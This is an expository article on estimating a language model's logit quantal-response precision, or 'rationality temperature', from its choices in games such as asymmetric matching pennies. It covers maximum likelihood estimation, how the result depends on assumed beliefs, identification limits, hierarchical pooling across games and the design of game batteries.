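# Measuring an AI model's rationality temperature from its choices in games, and whether the measure carries over to new games

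## What a rationality temperature is

Quantal response models, used in game theory and economics, describe players who usually pick the action with the highest payoff but sometimes pick a worse one. The less payoff a mistake loses, the more often they make it. The most common version, the logit model, summarizes this tendency in one number, the precision λ (lambda). The rationality temperature is its inverse, 1/λ. A player with a low temperature nearly always picks the action with the highest payoff, and its choices become close to random as the temperature gets very high.

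Economists developed these models to explain how people play games in laboratories. Researchers now fit the same equation to the choices of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Someone who hands bidding, pricing or negotiation to a language model would like to know how closely it will follow the incentives, and thousands of simple games can be run cheaply. Can one number, taken from a model's choices in such games, describe its behaviour in games nobody has tried, or with larger or smaller sums at stake? The answer is far from obvious even for people. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) warn in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, an introduction to the theory, that a precision which predicts well in one experiment may not in another with different subjects and payment rules.

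### Asymmetric matching pennies

In a normal-form game, the players choose once, at the same time, and a table lists what each earns for every combination of choices. The table below shows a game called asymmetric matching pennies, with Row's payoff first in each cell. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) adapted this game from one that economists had earlier run with students, and had six language models play it.

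| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | ku, u | u, 2u |
| **Row plays Bottom** | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Row wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column wants to mismatch. The base prize u sets the stakes, and the multiplier k changes only Row's prize in the top-left cell. At k = 2 the game is ordinary matching pennies, and at k = 8 Row earns four times as much for matching on Top as for matching on Bottom.

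The expected payoff of an action is the average it would earn, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Write P(Left) for the probability that Column plays Left. Then Top earns Row ku·P(Left) + u·(1 − P(Left)) on average, and Bottom earns u·P(Left) + 2u·(1 − P(Left)). Subtracting the second from the first gives Row's payoff gap:

Top minus Bottom = u·(k·P(Left) − 1)

The same subtraction for Column, whose Left earns u·P(Top) + 2u·(1 − P(Top)) and whose Right earns 2u·P(Top) + u·(1 − P(Top)), gives:

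Left minus Right = u·(1 − 2·P(Top))

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. Top is Row's best response when P(Left) is above 1/k, and Left is Column's best response when P(Top) is below one half.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities, one for each player, from which no player could gain by switching alone. In this game, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If Row always plays Top, Column should play Right, but then Row should play Bottom, so Column should play Left, which makes Top best for Row again. Both players therefore have to randomise, and a player who cares only about payoffs will randomise only when both actions have the same expected payoff. Setting both gaps to zero gives P(Left) = 1/k and P(Top) = 1/2. With k = 8 and u = 1, Row plays Top with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability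 0.125.

Oddly, Row's prize k determines Column's probability in this solution but not Row's own, even though k appears in Row's payoff gap. This is because Row's equilibrium probability must keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs do not involve k. So if Row's top prize quadruples, Row should still play Top exactly half the time.

### From Luce's rule to the logit rule

A small change in probability can reverse a best response. At k = 8, Row should play Top for certain if P(Left) is 0.126 and Bottom for certain if it is 0.124, although the two actions have almost the same expected payoffs in both cases. A more gradual rule came from mathematical psychology. Researchers such as Thurstone in the 1920s and Luce in the 1950s built models of choice from experiments in which people judged which of two lights or two sounds was stronger. People made more errors when the two were close in strength.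 In Luce's simplest rule, the probability of picking an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options.

If the strengths are expected payoffs, a player would choose between actions worth 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Goeree and colleagues point out that this rule fails when payoffs are negative, and that it responds to a constant added to every payoff, which should make no difference. Adding 10 to both payoffs changes the probabilities to 11/23 and 12/23, which are almost equal, although the second action is still worth only 1 more than the first.

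Replacing each payoff by an exponential repairs both. The result is the logit response, in which π(a) stands for the expected payoff of action a and the sum runs over every available action b:

P(a) = exp(λ·π(a)) / Σ exp(λ·π(b))

With two actions, this simplifies to P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·gap)), where the gap is action a's expected payoff minus the other action's. For a given λ, the probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same bonus to every outcome doesn't change it.

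At λ = 0, every exponential equals 1, so the player chooses uniformly at random, whatever the payoffs. As λ grows towards infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1 and the logit response approaches a best response. For values of λ in between, every action has some probability of being chosen, and that probability shrinks as the action's payoff falls further below that of the best action.

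The formula can also be derived by assuming that the player's choices are noisy. Suppose the player adds a random disturbance, divided by λ, to the expected payoff of each action and then takes the action with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit formula. The disturbance may represent a limit on the player's reasoning or, as economists usually assume, influences on the choice that the researcher cannot observe. The formula is the same either way, so a low λ does not by itself show that the player is irrational.

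The inverse, 1/λ, is the temperature, and it is easier to picture because it is an amount of payoff. When one of two actions is better by one temperature, the player picks it 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at two temperatures and 95% at three. A player with a temperature of 1 dollar quite reliably picks the better action when it is worth 3 dollars more, but chooses almost at random when it is worth 10 cents more. (The same temperature is 100 if payoffs are counted in cents.) The name comes from an analogy with statistical physics. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) describes a cold player as deciding almost deterministically and a hot one almost at random.

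*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites earlier behavioural studies that put human precision between about 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. That is a temperature between a quarter and a sixteenth of the payoff range. A player with precision in this range would choose the better of two actions between 60% and 83% of the time when their payoffs differ by a tenth of the payoff range.

Language models also have a sampling temperature, which, as Foster explains, sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which a model draws its next token (a word or a piece of one). It differs from 1/λ because its definition doesn't involve payoffs.

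### Beliefs taken as given, and beliefs that match play

The logit rule uses expected payoffs, which in a game depend on what the player thinks the other player will do. The simplest approach is to take that belief as given, whether or not it is accurate. For example, if Row thinks Left and Right are equally likely in the k = 8 game with u = 1, the gap in expected payoffs is 8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3. With λ = 1, Row will then play Top 95% of the time.

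*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical paper about a person who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares the person's aims. After the conversations, the person has an estimate of how good each action is and chooses among the actions with logit probabilities. The logit rule itself takes those estimates as inputs, and they don't have to match an opponent's noisy choices.

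A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) adds such a condition. In a QRE, every player responds noisily, expects the others to do the same, and holds beliefs that equal the others' actual choice probabilities. Mathematically, this is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that the response rule maps back onto itself. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. They proved that a QRE always exists and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero, and they fitted the model to data from several experiments.

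For asymmetric matching pennies, the equilibrium has to satisfy two equations at once:

P(Top) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λu·(k·P(Left) − 1)))

P(Left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λu·(1 − 2·P(Top))))

They have no neat algebraic solution, but they can be solved numerically with a pocket calculator. With k = 8, u = 1 and λ = 1, Row starts from the even-odds belief above and plays Top with probability 0.95. A Column player who knows this faces a gap of about −0.9 and plays Left with probability 0.29. That cuts Row's advantage from Top to 1.3, so P(Top) drops to 0.79, which raises P(Left) to 0.36. The changes shrink with each round, and the probabilities settle at about 0.84 for Top and 0.33 for Left, where each player is making a logit response to the other's actual choice probabilities.

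So a λ of 1 goes with 95% Top under one assumption about beliefs and 84% under the other. The same choice rate can also fit different temperatures, which is the problem for measurement. Suppose a player chooses Top 84% of the time. If the player holds the equilibrium beliefs, the temperature is 1. If the player thinks Left and Right are equally likely, λ is 0.56 and the temperature is about 1.8.

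Papers on language models do not always distinguish QRE from a logit response to assumed beliefs. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) define QRE as a fixed point in the standard way, but they estimate λ using a preset rule for the opponent's behaviour. In a bluffing game, for instance, they assume that the model's belief about being challenged starts at 0.4 and then changes by a fixed formula each round. They are therefore fitting a logit response to beliefs they supplied. They acknowledge this and treat λ as a summary of how sharply choices follow an assumed payoff index, which is a weaker claim than having measured a model's rationality.

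### Raising Row's own prize

At k = 2, Nash equilibrium and QRE both put every probability at one half, whatever λ is. When Row's prize changes, Row's probability of Top stays at 0.5 in Nash equilibrium, but in the QRE with λ = 1 and u = 1 it rises to 0.66 at k = 4 and 0.84 at k = 8. A bigger prize widens the gap in expected payoff in favour of Top, and a noisy player picks the better option more often when the gap is larger. Column responds by playing Left less often, which narrows the gap, but Column is also noisy and doesn't adjust enough to close it. Economists call this change in Row's play an own-payoff effect.

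People show it strongly. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had students play three versions of the game once each for real money, with 25 players in each role. The base prize was 40 cents, and Row's top-left prize was 44 cents, 80 cents or $3.20, depending on the version. The QRE column below illustrates the theory using λ = 1, with the base prize as the unit of payoff, and is not fitted to the data.

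| Row's top-left prize | Nash equilibrium (Top, Left) | QRE, λ = 1 (Top, Left) | Students (Top, Left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents (k = 1.1) | 0.50, 0.91 | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.08, 0.80 |
| 80 cents (k = 2) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.48 |
| 3.20 dollars (k = 8) | 0.50, 0.125 | 0.84, 0.33 | 0.96, 0.16 |

Nash equilibrium predicts Column's choices well and Row's badly. Goeree and Holt conclude that its prediction "seems to work only by coincidence, when the payoffs are symmetric". QRE correctly predicts the direction in which Row's choices shift in both lopsided games, but the students' choices shifted much further than QRE predicts at λ = 1.

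Changing λ does not fix the prediction. At k = 8, as λ increases from zero, the QRE probability of Top rises from 0.5 to a peak of about 0.85 near λ = 1.2. It then falls to 0.82 at λ = 2, 0.68 at λ = 5 and 0.60 at λ = 10, approaching the Nash value of 0.5. So a QRE in which both players share one λ never reaches 96% Top. With only 25 Row players, the gap could be due to chance, since 24 chose Top and QRE can predict at most about 21 on average. The result in the 44-cent game is harder to explain by chance. The QRE probability of Top there never drops below about 0.35, which would mean eight or nine players choosing Top, and only two did.

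The most likely cause is the condition on beliefs. These students played each version once, so they couldn't learn what the other side does and had to form their beliefs by introspection. A Row player at k = 8 who thought Left and Right equally likely would need a λ of only about 1.06 to play Top 96% of the time. When Goeree and Holt compared these results with games that subjects had repeated over ten periods, the own-payoff effect was still there but weaker, as one would expect if beliefs move towards actual play.

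Language models resemble the one-shot students here. At k = 8, the six models that Foster tested chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when told to reason before answering. These frequencies are outside the range that the shared-λ equilibrium can produce, and each model gave at least 360 replies in that role, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. A logit response to given beliefs can still fit the frequencies, but the researcher must then specify those beliefs, and the prompt described the other player only as "another participant".

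Data can contradict quantal response equilibrium (QRE) only if the theory restricts its random disturbances. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the most general form of QRE fits any behaviour in any normal-form game, because a researcher free to choose the disturbances can always find some that favour the actions people took. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) developed a restricted version, regular QRE, using axioms on the response function, including one that an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises. In matching pennies, restrictions of this kind confine the equilibrium to a region between even odds and the Nash point. The logit form with a single λ for both players is stricter and allows only a curve, which runs from (0.5, 0.5) at λ = 0 to the Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity.

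## Estimating the parameter from observed choices

Once a researcher has adopted the logit rule and decided what the player expects of its opponent, λ is the only unknown. Researchers usually estimate it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. McKelvey and Palfrey used this method when they introduced QRE.

### From counts to an estimate

As an invented example, suppose a language model plays Row in asymmetric matching pennies with u = 1, and chooses Top in 35 of 50 answers at k = 4 and in 45 of 50 at k = 8. Suppose also that it treats Left and Right as equally likely. Top is then worth 1 point more than Bottom at k = 4 and 3 points more at k = 8.

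For any trial value of λ, the logit rule turns these gaps into probabilities of Top: p₄ = 1/(1 + exp(−λ)) and p₈ = 1/(1 + exp(−3λ)). The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the 100 choices. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

log L(λ) = 35·ln(p₄) + 15·ln(1 − p₄) + 45·ln(p₈) + 5·ln(1 − p₈)

The log-likelihood is −69.3 at λ = 0, rises to a peak of −46.9 at λ = 0.76, and falls to −66.5 at λ = 2. A computer finds the peak by trying many values of λ. The estimate of λ is therefore 0.76, which gives a temperature (1/λ) of about 1.3 points.

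A sharper peak gives a smaller standard error. Here the standard error is 0.14, and the 95% interval for λ runs from 0.48 to 1.04. The temperature is 1/λ, so its interval runs from 0.96 to 2.1 and is lopsided around the estimate.

This interval assumes 100 independent choices. Rounds of one repeated game are not independent, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun use a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole games at random with replacement, refit λ to each resampled data set, and take the middle 95% of 2,000 estimates as the interval.

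The estimate depends on the player's choices only through their total expected payoff. At the peak of the likelihood, the fitted model must predict the same total that the actual choices had. Bland and Turocy (2024) prove this in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* for any game in which the researcher holds beliefs fixed. In the example, choosing Top gained the model 35 × 1 + 45 × 3 = 170 points over always choosing Bottom. A second model that chose Top only 20 times out of 50 at k = 4, but all 50 times at k = 8, would also have gained 170 points. It would get the same λ and the same maximised log-likelihood, although it mostly picked the worse action at k = 4. Only a game-by-game comparison of fitted and observed frequencies would reveal the difference.

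The calculation should also use the payoffs the player faced. Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose that their formula for the bluffing game pays players the value they claim, a rule left over from an earlier description of the game. The models played a game without this payment, so the fitted λ measures how closely their choices followed incentives that differed from those in the prompt.

### Three assumptions about the opponent

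The example assumed even odds for simplicity. There are two common alternatives, and the stricter one is to solve for the equilibrium. For each trial λ, the researcher finds the QRE and uses both players' probabilities to compute the likelihood of the data, so beliefs change with λ.

The other alternative takes the opponent's observed frequencies as the player's beliefs. Bland and Turocy trace this shortcut to work on auctions by Bajari and Hortaçsu in 2005, where the equilibrium was hard to compute. The shortcut is well justified if the players are in a QRE, because their beliefs are then correct and the observed frequencies in a large sample will be close to those beliefs. When the observed frequencies form an exact logit QRE, the two methods give the same λ.

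Real data rarely do. Bland and Turocy applied both methods to experiments with people, and the table also shows what the same frequencies give under even odds. The first row is a game by Selten and Chmura. The other four rows are stretches of play in an asymmetric matching pennies game by Ochs. In that game's Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability 0.2. The two games use different payoff units, so λ can be compared within a row but not between the games.

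| Data | Observed (Up, Left) | λ, solving for equilibrium | λ, observed frequencies | λ, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and Chmura, Game 1 | 0.079, 0.690 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| Ochs, periods 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 1.86 | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| Ochs, periods 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 0.70 |
| Ochs, periods 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 1.07 |
| Ochs, periods 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

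In the first row, the estimate of λ changes by a factor of twelve depending on which beliefs are used. In the last row, the same choices give an estimate of perfectly precise play under one method and random play under the other two.

The last row comes out this way because both actions earn nearly the same near a mixed Nash equilibrium, so small deviations determine which is better. Column played Left 28.5% of the time, slightly more than 20%, which made Up better for Row. Row chose Up less than half the time, which made Left better for Column. With observed frequencies as beliefs, both players mostly took the worse action, so the best-fitting λ is zero. When Bland and Turocy solve for the equilibrium instead, the closest point on the curve of possible equilibria is the Nash equilibrium itself, where λ is infinite. They show that the same thing can happen however close play is to Nash.

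No simple correction converts one estimate into the other. In matching pennies, which method gives the higher λ depends on the data. In some other two-action games, it depends only on the payoffs, and the method that gives the higher λ under some payoffs gives the lower one under others. In *Application*, a chapter of an online textbook, Bland explains dropping the observed-frequency shortcut for this reason after using it in an earlier paper.

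Some games have several quantal response equilibria at the same λ, so the researcher must decide which one the players are in. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a method that can handle such games. One player's choices can also fit two values of λ. In the k = 8 game, where the equilibrium probability of Top peaks near λ = 1.2, a Top rate of 82% fits both λ = 0.73 and λ = 2. The researcher needs Column's choices to tell these values apart, since Column would play Left 39% of the time at λ = 0.73 and 22% at λ = 2.

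When a language model answers a single prompt about an unnamed opponent, none of the three assumptions about its beliefs is clearly right. The model has had no chance to learn how anyone plays, which weakens the case for assuming either equilibrium beliefs or observed frequencies. Assuming even odds is just a guess. A researcher can report λ under each assumption, or avoid the problem by stating the opponent's probabilities in the prompt.

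### How much one choice reveals

Consider one choice between two actions with a known payoff gap Δ, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)) be the chance of taking the better one. If the player takes it, the log-likelihood is ln(p), and its slope with respect to λ is Δ(1 − p). If the player takes the worse action, the log-likelihood is ln(1 − p) and the slope is −Δp. Differentiating again gives −Δ²p(1 − p) in both cases. Reversing the sign gives the Fisher information, the standard measure of how tightly data constrain a parameter:

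information in one choice = Δ²·p·(1 − p)

The information from independent choices adds up, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. In the invented example, the 50 choices at k = 4 contribute 10.9 and the 50 at k = 8 contribute 38.2. The total is 49, so the standard error is 0.14.

A choice gives the most information about λ when the gap Δ is moderate. If the gap is very small, Δ² is close to zero, and players with quite different temperatures all choose nearly at random. If it is very large, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and they all take the better action nearly every time. Multiplying the information by λ² gives (λΔ)²p(1 − p), which measures precision relative to λ. This is largest at λΔ = 2.4, a gap of 2.4 temperatures, where the player takes the better action about 92% of the time. Each such choice contributes 0.44, so 100 of them give a relative standard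 error of 1/√44, or about 15%.

| Payoff gap, in temperatures | Chance of the better action | Expected mistakes in 100 choices | Relative standard error from 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38 | 41% |
| 1 | 73% | 27 | 23% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 8 | 15% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 25% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.03 | 68% |

The last two rows are too optimistic. At a gap of 5 temperatures, about half of all runs of 100 choices would contain no mistakes, and those runs give no finite estimate.

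To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in λ between two models, a researcher would need roughly 1,100 independent choices from each, even if every choice were at the best gap. That gap depends on λ, which the researcher doesn't know in advance and which probably differs between the models, so using games with a range of gaps is safer.

This formula applies when beliefs are fixed. If the researcher solves for the equilibrium instead, a higher λ also changes the opponent's play, which changes the gap. Near the peak of the Top probability at k = 8, this change cancels the direct effect of λ, so Row's choices give almost no information about small changes in λ.

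### Perfect play and systematically worse play

Suppose a model makes 40 choices with the same gap Δ and takes the better action every time. If p is the probability of taking the better action, the log-likelihood is 40·ln(p), which keeps rising as λ grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate of λ is infinite. The data still give a lower bound on λ. A player who takes the better action with probability 0.928, which corresponds to λΔ = 2.55, has a 5% chance of doing so 40 times in a row. So with 95% confidence λΔ is at least 2.55, and the temperature is at most 39% of the gap. The choices set no lower limit on the temperature.

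Repeating the same question helps very little. Even 400 best responses out of 400 only raise the bound on λΔ to 4.9. Shrinking the gap Δ works much better, because 40 best responses out of 40 at a tenth of the gap would raise the bound on λ tenfold. Software that limits the search range can also hide the problem. Pechon-Elkins and Chun search for λ between 0 and 5, so the estimate for a model that always took the better action would be exactly 5.

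At the other end, a negative λ best fits a player who takes the worse action more than half the time. The theory does not allow negative values, so the estimate stops at zero. Zero is also the value for a player who chooses at random, so the estimate does not distinguish the two.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun encountered this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any one round but both players do better if both cooperate. The six models with usable data cooperated in most rounds, GPT-4o-mini in 99.5% of them. This behaviour was extremely regular but went against the payoff formula, so all six received a λ of zero, with 95% upper bounds of 0.002 or lower.

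Such a narrow bound mostly reflects how badly the model fits, not how accurately λ has been measured. Suppose a player takes the worse action in 90% of 1,650 choices, at a gap of 1 point. As λ rises from zero, the log-likelihood initially falls at a rate of 660 per unit of λ. The usual 95% bound is the value of λ at which the log-likelihood has dropped by 1.35, which here is 0.002. A truly random player would produce a much flatter curve and a bound of about 0.08.

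### Recovering a known value

A researcher can test an estimator on simulated players whose λ is known. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did this for the bluffing game and the prisoner's dilemma, with true λ values of 0, 0.25, 1 and 2.5. They generated 200 simulated data sets for each combination of game, true λ and sample size, then estimated λ from each data set.

The estimates were essentially unbiased with as few as 18 games, and the real study had about 100 to 130 per model. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination. Problems appeared at extreme values of λ, as the information formula predicts. When the true λ was 2.5, one bluffing game provided only about 19% as much information as when λ was 1. When the true λ was zero, between 52% and 79% of the estimates were exactly zero. Chance alone would make about half of them zero, since random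 choices lean towards the worse actions about half the time.

The simulations show that the estimator works and the samples were large enough, provided that players follow the logit rule with the beliefs and payoffs the researchers assumed, as the simulated players were built to do. Pechon-Elkins and Chun name the zero boundary and the validity of the payoff formula as the real constraints, and simulations of this kind cannot test whether the formula is valid.

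### Why one game is not a test

If a model chooses the better of two actions 70% of the time when their expected payoffs differ by 1 point, λ = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 reproduces that rate exactly. Every other rate from 50% up to just below 100% also has a λ that reproduces it exactly. So if we take the player's beliefs as given, a good fit to one player's choices in one two-action game is no evidence for the logit rule.

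Haile and colleagues showed that the problem extends to every normal-form game when the disturbances are unrestricted. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, the reply by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), gives a simple example. Suppose option 1 has a payoff of 1 and option 2 has a payoff of 2. Option 2 gets no disturbance. Option 1 gets a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero. The player picks the option with the higher disturbed payoff, so it takes option 1, the worse option, 90% of the time. Changing the 0.9, and adjusting the −18 to keep the average at zero, can produce any other rate.

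The argument extends easily from one person to a game. Beliefs in a QRE match actual play, so the researcher can compute every expected payoff from the observed frequencies and then choose disturbances for each player in turn, producing a QRE that matches everyone's behaviour perfectly. This remains possible if the disturbances must be independent across actions or identically distributed, as long as the researcher doesn't impose both requirements. Collecting more data from the same game doesn't prevent it either.

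Goeree, Holt and Palfrey agreed that the theory needs restrictions, but argued that sensible ones are easy to state. Regular QRE requires that every action has some chance of being chosen, that choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs, and that an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises. It also requires that actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones, which rules out the rigged example. In one asymmetric matching pennies game, these conditions exclude five sixths of all possible combinations of choice rates, even without a formula for the noise. They also imply the own-payoff effect.

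This reply seems right but incomplete, because how much a restriction excludes depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-action game in which, once λ passes a threshold, the logit equilibrium puts almost no probability on one action. It permits nearly any division between the other two, provided that the Nash action gets at least as much as the other, so a close fit there would be little evidence for the model. The logit rule also excludes much less if the researcher fits a separate λ to each player. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey show that in the matching pennies game, two separate values are enough to reach any outcome that regular QRE allows.

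A stronger test is to keep λ the same across games. In the invented example, the first model chose Top 70% of the time at k = 4, which gives λ = 0.85 and predicts 92.7% at k = 8. It chose Top 90% of the time, a difference well within chance for 50 choices. The second model chose Top 20 times out of 50 in the first game, which gives λ = 0 and predicts a coin flip in the second, but there it chose Top all 50 times. Fitting each game separately, instead of using one λ for both, improves the log-likelihood by 12.2 for the second model and by only 0.05 for the first. An improvement of about 2 would be significant. The shared λ is 0.76 for both models, but it fits only the first model's choices well.

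This comparison assumes that the distribution of the disturbances stays the same when the payoffs change, which Haile and colleagues call invariance. They show that invariance has testable consequences even without the logit formula. Suppose a researcher changes the payoffs and ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoff improved relative to the player's average. The most improved action must then become at least as likely as before, and so must the top two combined, the top three combined, and so on. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops another test that does not depend on the logit formula.

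Economists disagree about how often studies have held λ fixed across versions of an experiment. Haile and colleagues wrote that papers typically estimate a new value for each version. Goeree and colleagues, in their 2018 introduction, say that using one model for all versions is the norm. Haile and colleagues also list earlier attempts that used a fixed distribution. One explained how play changed between versions of a single game, another formally rejected the assumption that the distribution stays fixed, and a third predicted poorly across different games.

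### Partial pooling across games

Fitting one λ to all the games, called complete pooling, hides real differences between them. Fitting a separate λ to each game, called no pooling, gives very unreliable estimates for games with few observed choices and infinite ones for games with no mistakes. Stan, a project that makes software for Bayesian statistics, describes a compromise called partial pooling for repeated yes-or-no data. In partial pooling, the statistical model also estimates how similar the groups are.

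A natural hierarchical model for λ has two levels. Choices within game g follow the logit rule with precision λ_g, and the logarithm of λ_g follows a normal distribution across games, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The researcher gives μ and τ prior distributions that express which values are plausible before seeing the data, then estimates μ, τ and every λ_g together. Using the logarithm keeps λ_g positive and treats doubling and halving as equally large changes.

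Each game's estimate is then roughly a weighted average of its own data and the overall mean. According to University of Toronto lecture notes on the general method, the weight depends on how much data the group has and how much the groups differ. If s is the relative standard error of a game's own estimate, the weight on its own data is approximately τ²/(τ² + s²). Suppose τ is 0.3. A game with 100 choices at the ideal gap has s = 0.15, so its own data gets 80% of the weight. A game with 100 choices at a gap of half the temperature has s = 0.41, so its own data gets only 35%. A game with 40 best responses out of 40 gets a finite estimate, based partly on the other games.

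Whether a rationality temperature carries over to new games depends more on τ than on any single λ_g. If τ is close to zero, one value of λ describes all the games. If τ is 0.3, a new game of the same kind should have a λ between about 0.55 and 1.8 times the typical value, with 95% probability. If τ is 1, that range runs from a seventh of the typical value to seven times it, so the typical value is little help in predicting λ for the next game.

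The method handles badly fitting games poorly because it uses the logarithm of λ, which is undefined when λ is zero or negative. A game in which the model reliably picks the worse action, like the prisoner's dilemma above, therefore pulls its λ_g towards zero and inflates τ for the whole set. A researcher who models λ_g directly and allows negative values would at least see which games cause this.

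The choice of prior also matters most where the data are weakest. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted λ separately for each model under three different priors, in an earlier Bayesian analysis that they have since replaced. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini varied only from 0.603 to 0.609 across the priors, but the estimate for Claude Haiku, which was close to the boundary at zero, nearly doubled from 0.032 to 0.058.

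## Choosing the games and recording valid answers

To find out how much λ varies between games, a researcher has to fit it to a varied set of them, called a game battery. The choice of games matters because in some, a careful player and a random one make nearly the same choices. The recorded answers also have to come from the model itself. In one published study, many of the recorded answers came from the software that read the model's replies.

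### What each kind of game can show

Nobody knows a model's temperature in advance, so the battery needs payoff gaps of very different sizes. Random payoffs don't guarantee this range. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), for example, drew each payoff uniformly between 0 and 10. In two-action games made this way, the actions differ by 2.3 points on average against an opponent who plays both equally often. For a model with a temperature of 0.25 points, the gap would be more than five times the temperature in about two thirds of these games, and the model would make fewer than one mistake per 100 choices in them. A better method is to generate far more games than needed and keep a set number from each band of gap sizes.

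Random payoffs also produce an uneven mix of game types. In three quarters of random two-by-two games, at least one player has a dominant action, which gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. One game in eight has only a mixed equilibrium, and one in eight has several equilibria. A researcher who wants enough of each type has to set quotas.

Games with a dominant action are useful because the researcher knows which action is better without knowing what the model expects its opponent to do. How much better it is can still depend on those expectations. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might pay 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Defecting then gains 2 points if the other player cooperates but only 1 if the other player defects. Raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1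 to 2 makes the gain 2 points in both cases, so a defection rate of 88% gives λ = 1 whatever the model expects.

A model may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because it values the other player's payoff, and the fit would then give a λ near zero. Games in which the dominant action is good for both players avoid this problem. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, included 28 in which the players' interests did not conflict as a sanity check, and the 15 models tested took the mutually best action almost every time. Near-perfect play gives little more than a lower bound on λ, so a battery also needs versions in which the dominant action is only slightly better.

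Games with only a mixed equilibrium are better for testing the logit rule than for measuring λ. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a random player and an equilibrium player can't be told apart, because both choose each action a third of the time. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used a version in which a win earns 3 points and a loss 1, except that when Rock meets Scissors, Rock earns 4 and Scissors 0. The equilibrium is a quarter Rock, half Paper and a quarter Scissors. This version also helps to distinguish between assumptions about players' beliefs. Against an opponent who plays all three actions equally often, Rock earns an average of 2.33 points, Paper 2 and Scissors 1.67, so a player who expects such an opponent should favour Rock. But λ is still hard to measure if play is close to equilibrium, where all three actions earn the same on average.

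In coordination games, the estimate of λ depends almost entirely on what the model is assumed to believe about the other player. One example is the stag hunt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026). Hare always yields 3, while Stag yields 4 if the other player also chooses Stag and 0 otherwise, so Stag is the better choice only if the other player chooses it more than three quarters of the time. Suppose a model always chooses Stag. If it believes the other player is equally likely to choose either action, it is always picking the worse one and λ is zero. If it believes the other player will choose Stag 90% of the time, it is always picking the better one and λ is infinite. Solving for a quantal response equilibrium doesn't give a single belief either, because at λ = 4 there is one equilibrium with 97% Stag and another with almost none.

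Players can also coordinate on something that payoffs don't capture. In a word-matching game run by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, two models had to name the same word, and any word was allowed. The models matched in the first round in 63% of the 264 games with usable answers. Because no word pays more than another, λ cannot explain this success. Coordination games therefore belong in a battery to test beliefs, but researchers should not rely on them to estimate λ.

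Finally, some games should appear at several payoff scales. Multiplying every payoff by ten produces, as *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) puts it, "the same game written in different units". If λ stays fixed, a player who took the better action 73% of the time will take it almost always after the change. If the rate stays at 73%, the fitted λ falls to a tenth, and the stable quantity is λ multiplied by the payoff scale. Testing at only one scale cannot distinguish these two cases. The comparison also needs games in which the model makes mistakes at the smaller scale, preferably games played once. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) rescaled a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which a player may cooperate to avoid later retaliation, a motive that the payoff gap for a single round does not include.

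### The prompt and the length of the answer

Foster's experiment is a good example to follow because it starts each decision in a fresh conversation, so the model cannot react to its earlier answers. In a related task where Foster did show models their previous choices, most tended to alternate, so their choices were not independent.

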